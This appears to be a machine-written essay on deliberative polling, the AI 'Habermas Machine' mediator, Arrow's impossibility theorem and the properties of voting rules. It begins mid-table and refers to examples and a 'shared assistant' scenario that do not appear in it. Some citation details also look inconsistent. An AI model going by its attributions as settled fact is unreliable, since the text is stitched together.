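| Moderate | Goals for electricity supply (three of the Texas polls) | +0.116 |
| High | Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport | −0.006 |

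S rose most on whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, from 0.515 to 0.803. The options on this question have an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half the New Haven participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. In both halves, S on revenue sharing rose mostly or entirely around the time the group discussed it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the increase.

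Participants who knew more at the end also showed a larger increase, averaging 0.147 against 0.052 for the rest. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning and thinking, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. Participants were also not simply coming to agree, since an index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

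These results support a narrower claim than the theory makes. Nine of the ten issues with low or moderate attention came from Texas electricity polls, so they are hardly ten independent tests. S is calculated from whichever line fits the rankings best, and a good fit doesn't prove that people had the same issue in mind. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions, so none of the polls shows deliberation removing a cycle.

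Discussion can change which option wins. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. Before the Australian weekend, 170 participants most wanted a directly elected president and 69 wanted one appointed by parliament. Afterwards, 67 wanted direct election and 209 wanted appointment by parliament. An aggregator who decides whether a group deliberates first may therefore be deciding the outcome.

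### How discussion can distort preferences

A change of this size is welcome if people were responding to good reasons, but discussion can also change minds in worse ways. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish three claims that critics make. Discussion may *homogenize* a group, making its members' attitudes more alike. It may *polarize* the group, moving its average attitude towards the extreme it was already nearer. Or it may produce *domination*, moving the group's attitudes towards those of its socially advantaged members.

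Homogenization need not be bad, since people who learn the same facts may sensibly reach the same view. It is worrying when people conform because they are outnumbered or want to get along. The fall in agreement that List and colleagues measured is evidence against widespread conformity, but they measured it across each poll's whole sample, so members of a small group could still have conformed to each other while the groups moved apart.

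Polarization is a particular risk when like-minded people talk mainly to each other. If a group's average attitude is +3 on a scale from −10 to +10, its members may hear mostly arguments for the positive side and finish with an average of +5. Random assignment to discussion groups and balanced briefings reduce this risk, but most political conversation happens without them.

Unequal influence in discussion is harder to remove. Moderators can stop confident people from taking all the time, but they can't make everyone equally fluent or equally free to spend a weekend deliberating. Deliberation may therefore give extra weight to the views of educated and talkative people, even if every vote counts equally. Private ballots before and after the discussion at least let organizers check whose views changed and in which direction.

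### The Habermas Machine

Good deliberation is also slow and expensive, which limits how many people can take part. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Science* that a language-model system could help. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and what the experiments found.

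Participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used the opinions to draft candidate group statements (32, for example). A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, which the group ranked. Each person then chose between the first winner and the winning revised statement. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

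Human mediators also wrote group statements for comparison, and just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the process, and participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more weight than that.

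These results come from small groups and the language models of 2024. Tessler and colleagues ran the replication themselves, with a demographically representative British sample, and the groups' positions converged on certain topics. Dryzek and List had a different effect in mind from this shift towards agreement, which could come from good arguments or from the appeal of a well-written compromise. The process helps with unequal voice by giving everyone the same chance to write, but a participant who writes one vague line gives the second model little to predict from.

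*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's (2025) argument that a system built to maximize endorsement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he never held that deliberation should be organized to end in consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the choice of training data, target and aggregation method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues' account of the mediator they developed partly supports this. They note that an earlier version tried welfare functions ranging from equal weight for everyone to sole concern for the most dissatisfied participant, and that designers could set the voting rule to amplify minorities. A mediator of this kind therefore applies its own aggregation rule before the group votes on anything.

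An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves them time but removes the main reason for deliberating first, which was for people to hear the arguments and revise their own preferences. A representative that changes its position is predicting what the person it represents would come to think, much like an aggregator who filters for informed preferences. The organizers could test the prediction by putting the arguments to a random sample of the people represented and asking what they now want.

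## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Whether or not its members deliberate first, a group needs a rule for combining their rankings. Majority voting on pairs can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, can pick an alternative that most people rank last. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, every rule based on rankings has some defect of this sort, because it violates at least one of five modest-looking conditions.

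### The five conditions

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile | Majority voting on pairs, used only when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, ties allowed | Majority voting on pairs, used for every profile |
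| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y | Always ranking A, B, C, whatever people want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | Copying one named person's ranking |

Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because a group chooses its rule before it knows its members' preferences. Even three people ranking three alternatives can produce 2,197 profiles, since each person has 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed.

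Arrow first defended social ordering by saying that collective choices should be rational in the way an individual's are. After the economist James Buchanan objected to treating a society like a person, Arrow argued instead that transitivity stops the outcome from depending on the order in which options are compared. In a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A group that starts with A against B and puts the winner against C will choose C, but if it starts with B against C and puts the winner against A, it will choose A.

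Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could justify rejecting the Pareto condition. His reasons for the independence condition are more contentious.

The non-dictatorship condition uses "dictator" in a technical sense, to mean anyone whose preferences always prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting Zelig always wins, so he counts as a dictator even though he influences nothing. An unrestricted domain excludes such cases, because a dictator then has to prevail even when everyone else disagrees.

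### The theorem and a proof

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of people. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two alternatives.

The proof below shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. A group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. The group containing everyone is decisive for every pair because of the Pareto condition.

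We first show that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose that in some profile the members of a group G prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the rule ranks x above y. By independence, it does the same in every profile where people split this way over x and y. Now take a third alternative z and a profile in which G's members rank x above y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The rule ranks x above y, because people split over x and y as before, and y above z, because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks x above z. This holds however the people outside G rank x and z, and by independence the rule's ranking of x and z depends only on how people rank those two. So G is decisive for x over z.

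Similarly, let G's members rank z above x above y, and let everyone else rank x below both z and y. The rule then ranks z above x and x above y, so G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two moves makes G decisive for every pair.

Next we show that a decisive group can always shrink. Take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, P and Q. Let P's members rank the alternatives A, B, C. Let Q's members rank them B, C, A, and let everyone outside the group rank them C, A, B. These are the three rankings that produced the majority cycle. Everyone in P and Q prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. There are two possibilities for A and C:

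- The rule ranks A above C. Only P's members prefer A to C, so P has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive for every pair.
- The rule ranks C above A or level with it. Since B is above C, B is also above A. Only Q's members prefer B to A, so Q is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. If we start with all 100 people, at most 99 such splits leave a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

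With infinitely many people, the shrinking might never end, and Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, notes that there may then be no individual dictator. His proof looks at one profile at a time. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the collective ranking matches somebody's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can change the collective ranking alone. If every profile is dictatorial, the same person is the dictator in all of them. If some profile isn't, we can use independence to rearrange people's rankings, without altering the collective one, until everyone agrees on a comparison that the collective ranking reverses, which violates the Pareto condition.

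Other recent proofs stay closer to Condorcet. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a simple procedure that takes any non-dictatorial rule and finds a profile that leads to a contradiction. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) generalizes that proof and restates the theorem as a claim about cycles. On this view, every non-dictatorial rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions can produce a cycle, and majority voting is the best-known example.

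### Restricting the preferences people can have

The shrinking step needs a profile in which each of three alternatives comes last for somebody. Single-peaked preferences rule out such a profile because nobody ranks the middle alternative last.

Among the 100 people, B wins because the 50th and 51st people in the line both favour it. Black's median voter theorem generalizes this. When an odd number of people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite, M, beats every alternative in a majority vote. Against an alternative to its right, M gets the votes of the middle person and everyone to their left, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the alternative. They are more than half the voters, so M wins. The same argument works for alternatives to the left.

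Majority voting also ranks the other alternatives. People's preferences among any three alternatives are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and there is no cycle. In the example, C beats A by 60 votes to 40, so the full ranking is B, C, A.

With an even number of voters, ties can make majority preferences intransitive. Suppose that 50 people rank C, A, B and 50 rank B, C, A. These preferences are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so transitivity requires A to at least tie with C, yet all 100 people prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a *phantom voter*, whose ranking is the same in every profile. A phantom who ranks B, C, A breaks both ties and makes that the collective ranking. However, whoever chooses the phantom's ranking decides close votes.

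The bigger problem with this approach is that the rule fails when preferences don't fit the line, and knowing a lot about people may not help. Suppose three people are dividing 100 coins, and we know that each cares only about their own share. If the possible divisions are A (60, 0, 40), B (50, 50, 0) and C (0, 10, 90), two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

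### Accepting less than a full ordering

The proof used the transitivity of ties only once, when it moved from "B is above C, and C is at least level with A" to "B is above A". Sen showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences must be transitive, some non-dictatorial rules meet the other conditions. One ranks x above y only if everyone prefers x to y, and otherwise declares a tie.

Allan Gibbard proved that all such rules are *oligarchies*. Some group is decisive, meaning that it gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the rule from ranking x above y by preferring y. To see why, suppose two different groups are both decisive. Let people in both groups rank x, y, z, people only in the first z, x, y, people only in the second y, z, x, and everyone else z, y, x. The rule ranks x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, although only the people in both groups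 want that. So the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive, and one smallest decisive group lies inside all the others. Nobody can overrule a member of that smallest group, because the people who did so would form a decisive group without that member.

If all 100 people are oligarchs, then responses A, B and C tie, because people disagree about every pair. If the oligarchs are the 40 supporters of A, the ranking is A, B, C, and the other 60 people have no power over it. A larger oligarchy is fairer but leaves more responses tied.

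We could require even less and forbid only cycles of strict preference. This condition, called *acyclicity*, guarantees that at least one alternative is unbeaten. With three alternatives, a rule that ranks x above y only if more than two thirds of people prefer x can satisfy acyclicity without giving anyone a veto. A person with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps can't all have more than two thirds support. But the largest majority among the 100 people is 65, so this rule leaves all three responses tied.

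The threshold must also rise with the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, it must exceed nine tenths. With 100 alternatives and 100 people, it must be unanimity, which gives everyone a veto.

No other rule can avoid vetoes in that last case. Suppose the 100 alternatives are arranged in a circle, and each of the 100 people ranks them in circular order, starting from a different one. For each pair of neighbours, 99 people prefer the earlier one and one person prefers the later. If 99 people could always overrule one, the collective preference would form a cycle. So at least one person must be able to block a preference that everyone else shares.

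### Choosing only a winner

The group sharing the assistant needs one response and may not need a full ranking. But choosing only a winner doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if we keep a natural version of independence. This version requires that if x wins and y doesn't in one profile, y can't win in another unless somebody changes how they rank x against y.

Suppose a rule picks A in the 99-person cycle. If everyone then moves B to the bottom of their ranking, the contest is between A and C, and C wins if the majority decides, because 66 people prefer C to A. Nobody has changed how they rank A and C, so the rule has violated this version of independence.

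The problem extends beyond majority voting, because we can build a collective ranking out of a rule's winners. Assume that no one ranks two alternatives equally, and that an alternative never wins if everyone prefers some other one to it. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order of the two, and see which wins. One of them must win, and by independence the result depends only on how people rank x against y. If we instead move three alternatives to the top, the winner also wins its comparisons with the other two, again by independence, so there are no cycles. This ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator. The rule's winner comes first in the ranking and is therefore always the dictator's favourite.

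### Giving up independence

That leaves independence, which many people regard as the least convincing of the five conditions. Arrow illustrated it with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He said the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But independence concerns what happens when preferences change, and the death changes only which candidates are available.

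Arrow later argued that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that independence excludes much more than preferences about unavailable options. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would rightly stop voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting the ranking of Bush and Gore, but it would also exclude their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

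The best reason for independence is that it prevents *spoilers*, alternatives that change who wins by splitting the vote. Under plurality voting, A beats B among the 100 people by 40 votes to 25. If the 35 people who rank C first moved it to last, B would gain their votes and beat A by 60 to 40, even though nobody had changed how they rank A against B.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts this reason but argues that independence is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. The Borda count gives x 145 points, y 110 and z 45. If the 45 people switch to x, y, z, then x still has 145 but y rises to 155 and overtakes it. This breaks independence, since everyone still ranks x and y as before. But z never split anyone's first-choice vote, and its position reflected something about how much the 45 people preferred x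 to y.

The inference rests on the assumption that, before seeing the rankings, we have no reason to expect different utilities from different alternatives. For example, if somebody's utilities for three alternatives are random numbers between 0 and 100, the highest averages 75, the middle one 50 and the lowest 25. The average gap between x and y is then 50 if z lies between them and 25 if it doesn't.

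Maskin's *modified independence* therefore lets the ranking of x and y depend on which of them each person prefers and how many alternatives that person ranks between them. This condition still rules out plurality voting, because the 35 people never ranked C between A and B, and it also rules out runoff elections. The Borda count satisfies the condition, since the points a person adds to x's lead over y depend only on those two facts.

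Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies his modified version of Arrow's independence condition and several conditions that nearly all familiar voting rules meet. The rule must treat people alike and alternatives alike, respond positively when an alternative rises in someone's ranking, and never jump from x ahead to y ahead without passing through a tie. If separate populations each arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also rank first when they vote together.

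The majority cycle shows why these conditions lead to Borda. Suppose equal thirds of the people rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If the rule put x above y, it would also have to put y above z and z above x, because renaming the alternatives changes only who holds which ranking. A ranking can't contain such a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the people here rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. If the share ranking x one place above y rises above two thirds, positive responsiveness puts x ahead, and x's Borda score also overtakes y's.

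Maskin's theorem assumes a continuous mass of voters. With exactly three alternatives, it also needs conditions beyond modified independence and equal treatment, because rules quite different from the Borda count can satisfy both and respond sensibly to votes. Gendler constructed such rules in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024). In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler proved that with four or more alternatives, only the Borda count satisfies equal treatment of people and alternatives, the Pareto condition and modified independence, even for a finite electorate. Maskin leaves open whether his result carries over to rules that choose only a winner.

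The weakness of modified independence is that an alternative's position in a ranking is good evidence of strength of preference only if nobody has chosen the alternatives to affect the count. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse wordings of A, and everyone ranks them just below A. The 40 supporters of A now rank two more alternatives between A and B, although they prefer A to B no more strongly than before. Under the Borda count, A previously lost to B by 80 points to 125, but now wins by 280 to 245. Dropping independence can also reward people for misreporting their preferences.

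One objection to independence is that it excludes information that judgments of fairness need. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines Ann with ten apples and two oranges, and Bob with three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's fruit. To check this, we need to know how each of them ranks the current division against one in which they swap all their fruit, even if nobody is proposing that swap. Under independence, we can't use these rankings when we decide whether to move an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann.

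Independence therefore seems a poor requirement for someone evaluating welfare from a fixed list of possibilities. It is much easier to justify when someone with a stake in the result chooses the list, as a developer does when it selects which responses raters will see.

### Grades that mean the same to everyone

People can also give more information than a ranking without saying how much they would gain or lose. They can grade each alternative in words such as "good" or "poor". Suppose the three groups in the 99-person cycle do this:

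| Group (33 people each) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Ranks B, C, A | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| Ranks C, A, B | Acceptable | Terrible | Good |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Good | Poor |

Ranking the responses by their median grades gives B, A, C, with no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, with an odd number of people, median grading meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The restated independence condition requires that the ranking of A and B depend only on people's grades for A and B. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading "changes the nature of voting".

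One drawback is that the result can go against a majority. B ranks above A here, although 66 people prefer A to B. Another drawback is that the grades have to mean the same to everyone. If the first group were harsher graders who called B "poor", B's median would drop to "poor" and A would win, even though nobody liked B any less. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading, therefore insist on a common language of grades. In 2016 the philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people's thresholds for the grades may differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

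Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result holds even when each person's utility can be measured exactly, unless we can also compare one person's utility with another's.

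## Choosing a voting rule

Because of Arrow's theorem, the 100 people have to choose among imperfect voting rules and decide which defects to accept. Choosing a rule would be easy if there were only two alternatives.

### Majority rule with two options

Suppose the group is choosing only between a verdict (A) and a survey of the main views (B). May's theorem says that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

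- It gives a result for every profile, though the result may be a tie.
- It is *anonymous*. If two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- It is *neutral*. If everyone swaps A and B on their ballot, A and B also change places in the result.
- It is *positively responsive*. If A is winning or tied and somebody shifts towards A, then A wins outright.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If A and B have 50 votes each, swapping them on every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one person then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner with 51 votes, and A keeps winning as more people move. By neutrality, B also wins whenever it has more votes.

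Other common rules each break one of the theorem's conditions. Requiring two thirds of the votes to change the status quo is not neutral, and giving the chair a casting vote is not anonymous. A group may have good reasons for using either rule. The theorem also assumes ordinal ballots, so 51 people with a mild preference outvote 49 who care a great deal.

### Rules for three or more options

All the rules in this table that use full rankings reduce to majority rule when there are two options, so May's theorem is no help in choosing between them. But they give different results for the 100 people, of whom 40 rank the options A > B > C, 35 rank them C > B > A, and 25 rank them B > C > A.

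| Rule | How it picks a winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | A, with 40 |
| Instant runoff (ranked-choice voting) | Drop the alternative with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots to their next choice, and repeat until one has a majority | C, by 60 to 40 |
| Borda count | One point for each alternative ranked below, summed over voters | B, with 125 points to C's 95 and A's 80 |
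| Copeland | Most pairwise wins minus losses | B |
| Minimax | Mildest worst defeat in pairwise votes | B |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons of pairs, and take its top alternative | B |
| Ranked pairs | Accept pairwise wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, and elect whichever alternative ends up on top | B |
| Split Cycle | Discard the smallest win in every cycle, and elect whatever is then undefeated | B |
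| Approval | Each person approves any number of alternatives, and the most approvals win | A, B or C |
| Score voting | Highest average of numerical grades | Depends on the grades |
| Majority judgment | Highest median grade | Depends on the grades |

Instant runoff drops B first, because only 25 people rank it first, and their ballots then go to C, which wins. Under approval voting, the result depends on how many alternatives each person approves. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with all 100 approvals. If the 25 supporters of B also approve C and everyone else approves only their favourite, C wins with 60. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia, 2025) gives an example with 100 voters and five alternatives in which five different methods elect five different winners.

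A rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Split Cycle all have this property, so they can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 people rank A > B > C, 35 rank B > C > A, and 25 rank C > A > B. B beats C by 75 to 25, A beats B by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Split Cycle discards C's win, the smallest of the three, which leaves A undefeated. Ranked pairs accepts the other two wins and skips C's, so it also elects A. Minimax elects A because A's only defeat is the smallest, and Kemeny's best ranking is A > B > C. Copeland ignores the size of the wins and declares a three-way tie.

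*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that minimax, ranked pairs, Split Cycle, Kemeny's rule and Dodgson's rule always agree when there are three alternatives. Condorcet proposed the same solution for this case in 1785. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) gives conditions similar to those in May's theorem that single out minimax, but notes that other sets of conditions single out other rules.

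With four alternatives, minimax can elect one that loses to each of the others. Suppose that A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by margins of at least three votes, and that each of them beats D by one vote. Minimax elects D because D never loses by more than one vote. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed the Split Cycle rule partly to avoid results like this. The wins over D are not part of the cycle among A, B and C, so Split Cycle keeps them and does not elect D.

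### Borda against Condorcet

The Borda count elected the Condorcet winner in the 100-person example, but not among Condorcet's 81 voters. The Borda and Condorcet winners also differ in a simpler example, where 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. A is most people's first choice and beats each of the other alternatives by 60 to 40. But B, which nobody ranks last, wins the Borda count with 140 points (60 from the first group and 80 from the second), while A, which 40 people rank last, gets 120.

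The mathematician Donald Saari has made perhaps the best argument for preferring the Borda winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the 81 voters, for whom Peter was the Condorcet winner and Paul the Borda winner. Thirty of the voters form a balanced cycle, with ten people for each of three rankings, and three more form a balanced cycle in the other direction. Saari argues that these 33 people cancel out. Among the other 48 voters, 28 rank Paul first and 20 rank Peter first, so Paul should win.

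A defender of Condorcet can reply that 20 of the 30 people prefer Peter to Paul, so they don't cancel out in that comparison. They cancel out only if their opinions of the third candidate, Jack, count as evidence about Peter and Paul. The cancellation argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already reject independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### What happens when more people vote

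A rule is *monotonic* if moving the winner up on some ballots never makes it lose. Instant runoff is not monotonic. In the encyclopedia's example, 6 people rank A > B > C, 5 rank C > A > B, 4 rank B > C > A, and 2 rank B > A > C. C drops out first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two people move A to the top, B drops out first instead and C beats A by 9 to 8, so A loses because two people ranked it higher.

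*Participation* requires that nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home. Instant runoff fails this test too, as the 100-person example shows. Suppose that 16 of the 40 people who rank A, B, C don't vote. A then has 24 first choices, B has 25 and C has 35. A drops out, its ballots go to B, and B beats C by 49 to 35. If the 16 people do vote, C wins, which is the result they like least.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner has the no-show paradox for some set of ballots. His proof needed 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) used a program that tests whether logical constraints can all hold together to find a proof that needs only 12.

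The argument starts with ten people. Two rank the alternatives ABDC (A first, C last), two rank them DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this set of rankings unchanged, so an argument that rules out A and B as winners also rules out C and D. Suppose A or B wins. If two people who rank ABCD join, the winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.

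- If it is A, let two people who rank BDCA leave and one who ranks ACDB join. A must still win, because those who left rank it last and the newcomer ranks it first. But C now beats every other alternative by 6 to 5.
- If it is B, let one person who ranks DCAB and two who rank CABD leave. The winner must now be B or D. If it is B, then B must still win after two people who rank BACD join, but A now beats everything. If it is D, then D must still win after one person who ranks ABCD leaves and three who rank DCBA join, but B now beats everything.

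Every case leads to a contradiction. The bound is exact, because the program also constructed a Condorcet-consistent rule for four alternatives that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters. With three alternatives, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies participation for any number of voters.

Holliday and Pacuit think that participation is too strong a requirement. Someone who ranks X above Y, with both in the middle, also adds a vote for whatever they rank above X, and in a cycle that vote may make X lose. They would require only that new voters never make their favourite lose or their least favourite win. Split Cycle and minimax meet both requirements, and ranked pairs meets neither. This weaker standard seems reasonable, but instant runoff still fails it, since the 16 people made C win by ranking it last.

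If the same alternative wins in two electorates, it should also win when their votes are combined. A rule that always elects an alternative that beats every other by majority can violate this. Suppose that one region has two people for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rule declares a three-way tie. In a second region, two people rank BAC and one ranks ABC, so B wins. B is a winner in both regions, but among all nine people A beats B and C by 5 to 4 each, so the rule elects A. If the rule instead breaks the tie in the first region, a similar failure occurs with a different second region.

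Every Condorcet-consistent rule therefore fails this test for some profile. In 1975 H. Peyton Young considered rules that are anonymous and neutral and that let a large enough group outvote any fixed group. He proved that the ones that pass the test are exactly the *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and add them up, as plurality and the Borda count do. Kemeny's rule comes closest to combining Condorcet consistency with passing the test. If two regions have the same best ranking under it, that ranking is also best for the merged electorate, because the numbers of agreements add up.

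### What happens when similar options are added

The alternatives in a set are *clones* if nobody ranks an alternative from outside the set between them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone doesn't affect whether an alternative outside the set wins.

Suppose the developer offers two wordings of verdict A, A1 and A2, and A's 40 supporters divide equally between them. Under plurality, each wording gets 20 votes and C wins with 35, although a single wording of A would have won with 40. Cloning hurts A here, whereas adding inferior copies of A helped it under the Borda count. Instant runoff handles the two wordings well, because when one is eliminated, its votes pass to the other.

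In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader received 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume that Gore would have won if Nader had dropped out. Some voters surely ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, so the two were not strictly clones, and independence of clones doesn't cover every case in which a losing candidate changes who wins.

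It also doesn't cover the 100-person example under instant runoff. B beats C by 65 to 35 when A isn't on the ballot, but adding A makes C win, even though a majority prefers B to A. The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, had roughly this pattern. Holliday and Pacuit call a rule *immune to spoilers* if this can't happen. Split Cycle is the only rule they compare that is immune to spoilers, is independent of clones and can settle cycles. However, it sometimes leaves several alternatives undefeated, and the group then needs a tiebreaker.

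*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one of strategic nomination, in which candidates gain by entering or withdrawing. It also studies a stricter condition, which requires the rule to choose among the clones as it would if they were the only candidates. Most rules known to be independent of clones fail this condition, but a variant of ranked pairs satisfies it.

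This table compares the rules on all these tests. For rules that use grades, alternatives are clones if each person gives them all the same grade.

| Rule | Condorcet consistent | Monotonic | Participation | Merged electorates | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
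| Minimax | Yes | Yes | Only with three alternatives | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | For rankings, not winners | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score voting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority judgment | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Approval and score voting look best on the clone test, but only because voters give approvals or scores instead of rankings. Both rules pass if people grade each alternative on its own merits. If people approve whatever is better than the average of the list, adding an alternative can change which of the others they approve.

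### Matching the rule to the purpose

A group that wants a fair procedure has good reason to choose a Condorcet-consistent rule. If the rule elects a Condorcet winner, no majority can complain that it preferred another alternative. If people with a stake in the result can add alternatives, ranked pairs or Split Cycle is safer than minimax or Copeland. Plurality is easier to explain and count than any of these, but it can elect A when 60 of 100 people rank A last, which is hard to defend.

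A group that wants to maximize welfare should be more interested in the Borda count or score voting. In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose that everyone gets 2 units of welfare from their first choice, 1 from their second and none from their third. B then produces 140 units and A produces 120, the same as their Borda scores. But if the 60 people get only half a unit from B, its total falls to 110 and A is better. The Borda count therefore works well only if ranks reflect strength of preference on average, as Maskin assumes in defending it. Score voting lets people report strength directly, but two people with equally strong preferences may give different scores, such as 8 and 5.

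If the rankings are evidence about a correct order, there is a good argument for Kemeny's rule. Suppose that each comparison a person makes is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and that errors are independent. If the true order is B, C, A, the probability of the 100 people's rankings is proportional to *p*^185 × (1 − *p*)^115, because 185 of their 300 comparisons agree with that order and 115 don't. Fewer comparisons agree with any other order, which makes the rankings less probable, so Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be correct. The argument fails if some people are much more reliable than others or copy each other's mistakes.

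Majority judgment suits a panel that is grading against a shared standard, because a few extreme grades hardly move the median. The encyclopedia shows how far this can take it from other rules. Five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A has the highest average (2.6), B has the highest median (3), and C is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five voters grade it above each of the others.

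### When the winner is hard to compute

A computer can find the winner quickly under most of these rules, even with millions of voters. Kemeny's rule is harder, because the obvious method is to check every possible ranking. Three alternatives have only 6 rankings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have more than two quintillion. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding the best ranking is *NP-hard*, as is computing scores under Dodgson's rule. A method that solved every large case of either problem quickly could also be used to solve many other problems quickly, such as timetabling, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

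Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because majority preferences can form cycles. When they don't, the best ranking follows those preferences. Otherwise, the rule has to override some majorities, and when cycles overlap, breaking one with the smallest possible override may mean that breaking another takes a larger one.

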